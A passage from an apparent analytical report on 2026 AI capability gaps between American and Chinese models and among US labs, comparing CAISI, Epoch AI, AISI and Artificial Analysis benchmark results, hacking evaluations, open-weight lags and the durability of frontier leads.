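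| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |

The three large gaps are in hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond), rewriting software tools in another programming language (PortBench) and abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2). On the other six tests the average gap is 4 points.

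Both models got nearly everything right in mathematics, so their near-tie doesn't show that they are equally good at it. The test used contest problems for advanced high school students, and GPT-5.5 solved every problem in one of the three sets. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, was still well behind American models on much harder problems.

CAISI weights the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. The table has only one test each for cyber and abstract reasoning, so each of those tests counts three times as much as a mathematics test. The plain average of the nine gaps is 14 points, while the average with CAISI's weights is 20. Both weightings are reasonable, because whether hacking should count as much as all of mathematics depends on what the reader wants to know about the models.

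GPT-5.5 has 14 times the odds of solving a given task but leads by only 5 or 7 points on some tests, partly because test scores average over easy and hard tasks. If half the tasks on a benchmark were easy for DeepSeek V4 Pro (a 90 percent chance of success) and half were nearly impossible (1 percent), it would score about 45 percent. GPT-5.5, with 14 times the odds on every task, would score only 56 percent.

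But CAISI's method also assumes that a single number describes each model's ability in every domain, which fits these results only roughly. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, although its overall score is 199 points lower. Those four differences are small and may be noise, but the contrast with the other five tests is large enough that "14 times the odds" is best read as an average across different skills.

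To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model about as capable as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, about 8 months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 8-month gap is therefore backward-looking.

### DeepSeek's choice of tests

When CAISI applied the same reasoning to the benchmark results that DeepSeek had published, the lag was only about 2 months, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about that old.

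This could happen without DeepSeek inflating any scores. On the science and mathematics tests in CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4 Pro was ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 or within a point of it. A company that reported only tests of this kind would accurately conclude that its model was level with one released two months earlier. DeepSeek's report included none of the three tests with large gaps, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Claude Opus 4.6.

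There are at least two possible reasons why DeepSeek V4 Pro does worse on the omitted tests. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to well-known public benchmarks, either deliberately or by training on data that contained the questions. Or the omitted tests may demand more of the skills in which the model is weak. CAISI's results can't separate these explanations, because the least public tests are also among the hardest for the model.

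The 2-month figure is CAISI's inference from DeepSeek's data, and DeepSeek's own estimate was longer. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, quotes DeepSeek's estimate, from its technical paper, that the model trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". DeepSeek and the American government therefore agreed that the model lagged, but the government's estimate was nearer to eight months.

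### Objections to the unpublished tests

In an online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter took CAISI's results to mean that DeepSeek had tuned its model well for public benchmarks and that the model was less generally intelligent on unseen tasks. The commenter added that a less charitable reader could say the US government had found US models to be best at tests only the US government can run. A tester who overlooks technical faults in one side's runs can tilt the result, and the commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

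CAISI comes closest to answering this when it says it had "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite". That means it did not pick tests after seeing which models did badly on them, but the suite could still have favoured American models from the start.

The complaint about secrecy fully applies only to PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. The ARC-AGI-2 questions are not public either, but they belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, a private organisation. CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond from challenges on a platform at Arizona State University and describes the benchmark as public. Leaving out PortBench would reduce the weighted average gap from 20 points to about 17, so the lag does not depend on it.

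The worry about technical faults is harder to dismiss. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented hardware with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, while PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond require a model to work through many steps with software tools. Reproducing the GPQA score doesn't show that this part of the set-up worked equally well for every model. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the hacking test from a subset of the challenges. Small choices in the set-up can change scores. When CAISI later tested another Chinese model, the model scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt that its developer had supplied.

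Comparing results from other testers is the best check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 70 of its own tests of narrow hacking skills. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, AISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That is a lag of 5 to 8.5 months. AISI sometimes works with CAISI, so it isn't fully independent.

A Chinese assessment matches CAISI's table quite well. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, considers Chinese models broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and in using tools.

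### Epoch AI's index and the gap in months

Epoch AI also uses item response theory, but it works with a model's total score on each benchmark instead of with single tasks. As scaling01 explains, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has two numbers for every benchmark. The difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50 percent, and the slope is how sharply scores rise around that point:

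expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

Since GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 by definition, it should get half the marks on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150. The slope gives less influence to benchmarks that barely separate good models from bad ones. CAISI's version has no slope, so it treats every task as equally good at telling models apart. The ECI can cover several years of models because it doesn't require every model to have been tested on every benchmark.

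In the data behind the seven-month average, the highest Chinese score in December 2025 was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The American frontier had passed that level on 16 April 2025 with OpenAI's o3, so the Chinese frontier was nearly eight months behind when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. That gap would grow by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release.

Single scores can also be quite uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which includes GPT-5.2's score of 152. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking has almost the same score but a much narrower interval, 142.8 to 147.0. That whole interval is below the one for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which starts at 151.5.

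The seven-month gap is an average over three years, so it does not really measure spring 2026. For spring 2026, we can use Epoch AI's score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 149.2. Under Epoch AI's one-point rule, the matching American model is GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier. CAISI had picked the same model. Epoch AI cannot have used PortBench, so this agreement is stronger evidence against the charge of bias than anything in CAISI's own account.

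Stanford HAI's figures allow a rough conversion of its 39-point gap into months, though it did not make one itself. The best American score on the Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the gap equals about five months of progress.

| | Stanford HAI | CAISI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
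| Chinese model | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Scores | 1,503 and 1,464 | 1,260 and 800 | 158.7 and 149.2 |
| Gap as a percentage of the lower score | 2.7% | 57.5% | 6.4% |
| Gap in months | about 5 | about 8 | about 8.5 |

CAISI and Epoch AI compared the same two models and agreed on the lag, but the models' scores differ by 57.5 percent in one comparison and 6.4 percent in the other. The three results, measured in months, are much closer together than the headlines suggested.

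A difference of about three months remains. Some of it may come from the rough conversion, and some from the newer American model in the other two comparisons. The Arena also differs in measuring which answers people like. The tests of difficult tasks are probably the better guide to safety slack, because the dangers in the race models come from what the most capable system can do.

A government that believes the gap is "effectively closed" would make different decisions from one that believes it is eight months. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example (dropping all precautions gains 12 months, and the runner-up's enmity is 1), an 8-month lead allows a safety level of 0.67 and a 5-month lead allows 0.42. A government that took "effectively closed" to mean no lead would conclude that it could not take any precautions without falling behind. A badly chosen percentage could therefore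 increase the pressure to race even if the models had not changed.

### Smaller gaps in summer, delays in November

Later figures mostly showed the gap narrowing over the summer. The most quoted series came from Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, which estimated the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The figure of around 3 percent that China Daily reported in October also came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which linked the fall to DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September.

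These percentages aren't comparable with Stanford HAI's 2.7 percent because the two organisations used different measures. Someone who plotted them together would wrongly conclude that the gap more than tripled between March and May and then shrank again by October. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts referred to rankings on LiveBench, a set of tests with checkable answers, but neither news report explains how they calculated the percentages. If they used test scores out of 100, the gap will tend to shrink as the best models approach full marks, as it did in CAISI's mathematics tests.

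The direction of the series is more credible than its level, because other measurements moved the same way:

- In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that Chinese model, released in June, with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months.
- AISI found in the tests that Clark describes that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking skills, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
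- On the ECI, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.5 points in April to 5.2 on 1 September. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, 5.2 points are about four and a half months.

The drop in CAISI's estimate of the lag from eight months to six may be partly due to a change in the tests. Its July results include no abstract reasoning benchmark, so ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had been 33 points behind, no longer added to the measured gap. CAISI's next publication on a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only hacking and gave no overall lag.

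Epoch AI's most recent estimate of a lag is the four-month average, mentioned earlier, between open-weight and closed models. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) note that this is slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. Although many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, the estimate doesn't measure the gap between countries, because it includes open American models on the trailing side and leaves out closed Chinese ones such as Qwen3-Max.

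Some Chinese experts think the gap is even smaller. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and had since narrowed the gap to two or three months, or roughly one generation of models. Zhang gave no method for this estimate, which is similar to the lag CAISI inferred from DeepSeek's own benchmarks.

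Expectations reversed in November, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. This warning was a prediction, not a new measurement, and nine months would be only slightly more than the gap CAISI and Epoch AI had found in spring.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives fairly concrete reasons for the warning. The Chinese firm Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November but missed that date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. An American rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese firms' access to large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres. Moonshot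 expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the firms, who may have reasons to stress the damage.

At the ECI's usual rate, the American frontier would gain about 7 points during a six-month delay at Moonshot. That would more than double the September gap between the countries only if the other Chinese firms were delayed as well, because the gap depends on whichever Chinese firm releases the next strong model, not on Moonshot alone.

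The delays also affect what we can infer about a pause from a lag measured in months. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate China's own computing power, talent and data from what its firms obtain from the United States, including distilled answers and smuggled chips. If Z.ai's model is late because it can no longer learn as much from American models, some recent Chinese progress depended on American progress. In that case, a lag measured while both sides were racing would probably understate the time available during a pause.

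## July 2026: Kimi K3, close behind in some skills and far behind in others

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and within days commentators had used this one model to place China anywhere from level with the United States to eight months behind. With 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), it was the largest open-weight model so far, though Moonshot released the weights only on 27 July, according to Cross (2026), in *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*. Moonshot itself wrote in the announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Kimi K3*, that Kimi K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

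### A first place in web design

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* relied mainly on two rankings from the Arena, a website where users vote for the better answer. One ranking covers front-end coding, building the part of a website that visitors see. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave chinese dominate open frontier models* lists its scores as 1,679 for Kimi K3, 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual Elo formula, users would prefer Kimi K3's page to Fable 5's in about 57% of comparisons.

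The other was the Arena's general ranking of text answers, where Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship in June. Axios wrote that Kimi K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago", which implies that the Americans still had a short lead. The next day, in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Axios softened the claim to "all but erased".

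Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI investor and White House technology adviser, cited the front-end result on 17 July when he warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race. Sacks, who was arguing for light regulation, used one firm's lead in one subdomain as a reason for the whole country to move faster.

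### Weeks on one index, months on another

In a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the gap, usually estimated at six to eight months, had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

One widely used index supports him. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, scored Kimi K3 at 57, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was 37 days old at the time and Opus 4.8 was 49 days old, so scaling01 put the lag on this index at 1.2 to 1.6 months.

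On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the lag was about three times as long. scaling01 calculated a preliminary, unofficial score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March, so the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The two indices differ mostly in what they test. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. Artificial Analysis ranked it first at automating work across business software and second at long office assignments. The estimated ECI score also drew on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025.

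Moonshot's own tests had a similar slant. Of the 35 benchmarks it published, 24 measured vision or agent tasks and none measured hacking. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general capability. That seems about right, but the ECI estimate for Kimi K3 was quite uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Moonshot's best score in Epoch AI's September data, 157.3, is nearly two points higher than the estimate. If the American scores had not changed since spring, the lag would be close to the lower end of the range, at about 4.4 months.

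Thezvi pointed out that the preliminary score was also on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. This suggests that Chinese firms have kept improving at their previous speed, which counts against the sudden change that Axios and Fedasiuk both described. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the Wharton School, likewise wrote that Kimi K3 was roughly where he would have expected it. The September score would put the model above the line, but only by about a month and a half of progress.

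People who thought Axios was wrong still disagreed about the size of the gap. thezvi guessed six months and thought it was at least four. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated about eight, mainly from the quality of Kimi K3's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. thezvi thought Moonshot was closer to the frontier in the later stages, so the lag can differ even between stages of making a single model.

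### The British and American hacking tests

A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published the first official results on hacking, and Kimi K3 did much worse there than in the general rankings. One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real software flaws to measure how far a model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the highest level of attack on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

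The other test simulated an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable American models had done so in six and seven out of ten. With samples this small, one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

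Both organisations called the evaluation preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The organisations also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which would otherwise have blocked some of the tasks.

It isn't clear why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at coding. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Anthropic's models, which refuse advanced hacking requests. But the weakness may predate Kimi K3. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, it found only a modest improvement on an older DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

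### Four months behind with less than half the score

Kimi K3 looked further behind the frontier in hacking than in general, but CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published two weeks before the joint evaluation, seems to show the opposite. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall, while in hacking it matched the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6.

The main reason is that CAISI measured GLM-5.2's lag in time, at four months, whereas the headline results for Kimi K3 were differences in scores. GLM-5.2's scores in CAISI's report look just as bad. On ExploitBench it got 21.4 percent, while the leader, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected organisations in April, got 57.2 percent.

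Suppose the best American model scores 20 in February and 60 in June, and a Chinese model scores 20 in June. The Chinese model is four months and 40 points behind. If the American score had risen only to 30 by June, the Chinese model would still be four months behind, but the gap would be 10 points. A backward-looking lag doesn't measure how much the leader has improved since it passed the follower's level.

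American models had just become much better at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the progress of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April as among the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 matched, came out two months before that jump.

UK AISI and CAISI did not convert Kimi K3's result into months, but the two reports together allow a rough estimate. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which was about as good as Opus 4.6 from 5 February, so its lag was probably no more than about five months. It was well below Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, so its lag was at least three. (GLM-5.2's own ExploitBench score differs by 3 points between the reports, too little to affect this.)

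| What is compared | Kimi K3's lag behind the American frontier |
|---|---|
| Web design (Arena) | none |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Hacking (rough estimate) | 3 to 5 months |
| ECI (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | more than 7 months |

Measured in months, Kimi K3 was about as far behind in hacking as on the ECI, and further behind in mathematics. Hacking looks like the exception in the scores because the best American models had improved so quickly at it.

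The choice of hacking test also matters. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 on a scale fitted to several kinds of hacking tasks, but its estimate for Kimi K3 used only ExploitBench, so it is less certain. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that need a specific skill and nearly seven months behind on the simulated company network. AISI gives less weight to the second figure because it rests on few simulations. A model may also get stuck in a long attack because it loses track of its plan, not because it lacks hacking skill.

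### Chinese models and open-weight models

Many people took Kimi K3 as evidence about two gaps at once. In Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models, wrote that "either the open-to-closed or American-to-Chinese" gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

These gaps can differ because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. Kimi K3, for example, became the best Chinese model on 16 July, but GLM-5.2 remained the best open-weight model until Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July.

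Epoch AI's four-month average for the gap between open and closed models only covers the period up to 28 May, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out. To measure the gap on each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better.

The test for "significantly better" favored the open models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of those runs. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

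This rule probably explains much of the difference from the seven-month average gap between the United States and China. In Epoch AI's data for early 2026, the best open-weight model was usually also the best Chinese model, such as Kimi K2.5 from late January and Kimi K2.6 from 20 April. The leading models were American in both comparisons. Because the two comparisons involve nearly the same models, the openness of the weights can't explain a three-month difference. The seven-month figure also covers a longer period.

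Epoch AI thinks four months may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the leading closed firms don't always release their best models.

### Misuse, prices and the national lead

For misuse, the most important gap is between open and closed models in the dangerous skill itself. The developer's nationality makes little difference to someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers. The developer of a closed model can monitor users, block requests or withdraw the model, but once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. AISI therefore treats open models' lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have similar models without safeguards.

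The published lags in hacking look backward, though, measuring how long ago the leading models could do what open-weight models can do now. Preparation time depends on how long open-weight models will take to match the current leaders. AISI warns that its results don't predict when open-weight models will repeat April's jump. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models reaching the general level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, while thezvi expected open models to get there within a few months of Kimi K3. Defenders who planned around a backward-looking lag of four months could have more or less time than they expected.

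A model that lags behind can also still be dangerous. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It helps a small business little that American models do this more reliably. Ordinary attackers also can't get the American models with the system-level safeguards off, as the testers did. The gap in what attackers can use is therefore smaller than the gap between 32 and 76 percent, and Kimi K3 might even be more useful to some of them.

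Commercial pressure depends on what customers get for their money, so the Artificial Analysis index is more relevant here than results in hacking or hard mathematics. The index puts the average cost of a task at $0.94 with Kimi K3, $1.04 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Flanders-China gives $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Kimi K3 was thus much cheaper than Anthropic's models but only about 10 percent cheaper than OpenAI's, and it cost about three times as much as GLM-5.2. Other American firms faced pressure because their models were worse than Moonshot's. Lambert ranked Moonshot third among all developers, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

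Open weights add to the pressure because other companies can sell the same model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of the launch. This shortage would have protected Moonshot's American competitors if the model had stayed closed, but after 27 July anyone with enough chips could run K3.

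It is less clear that commercial pressure speeds up frontier development. A firm losing customers may release its next model sooner. But Lambert agrees with Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, that strong open-weight models slow frontier development because they reduce the profits closed firms can invest in future models and make it harder for those firms to raise money. Ball's employer competes with these models, which gives him a reason to stress their drawbacks. Lambert, who favours open models, considers the slowdown a benefit.

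A comparison of which country leads in AI should cover each country's best models across many skills, including models the public cannot use. Mythos Preview belongs in this comparison, and scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161, 5.5 points above Kimi K3's preliminary score. Officials used narrower evidence. According to a post on Damus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the joint hacking evaluation to declare American dominance in AI. Sacks, who served in the same administration, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from web design within about a week of Lutnick's statement.

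Moonshot's next model is another reason to be careful with hacking scores. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of every other model, including GPT-6 Astra at 53. Artificial Analysis had evidently changed its scale, since the older Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July. By 4 December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models.

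This time Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's hacking skills by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot described how it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks. For an open-weight model, this makes more sense than teaching it to refuse, because users can easily undo refusals, although someone with enough data and computing power might train the skill back in. A low hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be good news about misuse, but weak evidence of what Moonshot could build if it wanted to.

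## Autumn 2026: how far the leading American firms are ahead of one another

All of these comparisons set China's best model against the best American one, and the firm that made the American model kept changing. Between early September and mid-November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each came first on at least one of two indices, the ECI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

### Releases from September to November

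| Date in 2026 | Model | Firm | ECI | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 164 | 53 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 166, later 169 | 53 |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Meta | – | 44 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | – | first place |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 | 65, first place |
| by 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | about 174 | 62, second place |
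| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | – | third place |

GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came out two days apart in September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra 2 points ahead on the ECI overall but 3 points behind in software engineering. On the other index, the result depended on the version. In *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), Le Recul complained that everyone was reporting a 66 to 61 win for Anthropic from an outdated version, when the current version had the models tied at 53.

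By 23 October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was leading the Artificial Analysis index with 58. Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try, overtook it five days later. Carbon's score must have been between 58 and 62, because Artificial Analysis (2026) describes Gemini 4 Neon as a small gain over Carbon, and Neon ranked below GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic stayed in first place from late October onwards if one counts only generally available models.

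Fable 5.2 then set a record on the ECI, scoring 174 in Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's score had been 166 in September and probably rose because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move earlier scores by a few points, as Globaia notes. Subtracting Astra's September score from Fable's November score would therefore give a lead of 8 points instead of 5.

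About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the ECI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that it was 3 points behind Fable on the Artificial Analysis index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and finance, despite poor results in software engineering. OpenAI had shown the same weakness on a different test in September, so it is probably real.

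The firms look closer still on ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither new model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

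### Four months of progress, matched in eight days

The ECI usually rises 14 points a year, so Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equaled 130 days of progress, but OpenAI caught up within 8 days.

A main reason for the difference is that dividing the lead by the rate treats OpenAI as if it had started work on its next model on 9 November, when Fable 5.2 came out. GPT-6 Astra was already 67 days old by then, and OpenAI had presumably been improving on it the whole time. Counting the 130 days from Astra's release on 3 September gives 11 January 2027, 63 days after Fable 5.2's release.

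OpenAI also beat that date by 55 days. It gained 5 points in 75 days or less, a rate of at least 24 points a year.

The first error is easy to correct by subtracting the age of the rival's latest model from the lead in months. The second is harder to correct because nobody outside OpenAI could have known in early November how fast the company was improving.

The backward-looking gap gives a different result again. On 9 November OpenAI's best model was zero days behind Anthropic's, because Fable 5.2 was the first Anthropic model to pass GPT-6 Astra's score.

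An earlier lead of similar size lasted much longer. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous best model by 6.6 points, and no competitor passed its score until DeepSeek-R1 did 130 days later. So a large lead in points can last for days or months, depending on what rivals already have in preparation.

### If Anthropic had waited a month

Suppose Anthropic had held Fable 5.2 back until 9 December for more safety testing. A board that relied on the four-month figure would have expected to have about three months of lead left at release. Instead, Anthropic would have lost its 8 days alone in first place, then spent about three weeks with its best public model well behind GPT-6.2 Astra before drawing level on release.

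That is a real but fairly small disadvantage, and it might have been smaller. OpenAI can't have built GPT-6.2 Astra in a week, so the model must have been nearly ready when Fable 5.2 came out. If OpenAI timed its release to respond to Anthropic's, it might have released later had Anthropic waited. The 8 days between the releases would then partly reflect OpenAI's choice of date, not just its ability to catch up.

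The four-month figure is more useful for deciding how much testing a model needs. It describes how much capability improved, and a model four months ahead of the usual pace probably has more new abilities to check than a minor update. The figure is a poor guide to how long a firm will stay in first place.

The value of first place also varies. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. It is also slow and expensive at its highest setting, averaging 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). Many customers would therefore hardly have noticed if its release had been delayed by a month. Investors might have, because Anthropic was due to go public on 19 November, ten days after the release.

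### Eleven changes of leader since 2023

To judge whether 8 days is unusual, we can trace first place on the ECI back to GPT-4. The dates and scores up to June 2026 come from the table that Epoch AI used on 1 September, and the last two rows use the later scores given above.

| Firm taking first place | Date | Model | Points above the previous best | Days until another firm led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
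| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | – | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 6.6 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3 | 2.4 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 23 |
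| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 86 |
| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 67 |
| Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | tied within 8 |

First place passed from one firm to another eleven times but never left the United States, as long as Google DeepMind counts as American. OpenAI led for 81 percent of the time up to 9 November 2026, and whenever Anthropic or Google overtook it, OpenAI regained the lead within three months.

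The length of a lead also depends on whether one follows models or firms. Epoch AI found in August that GPT-4 had led for longer than any model since, and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. OpenAI as a firm has had three leads of about six or seven months since GPT-4, because it kept replacing its own best model.

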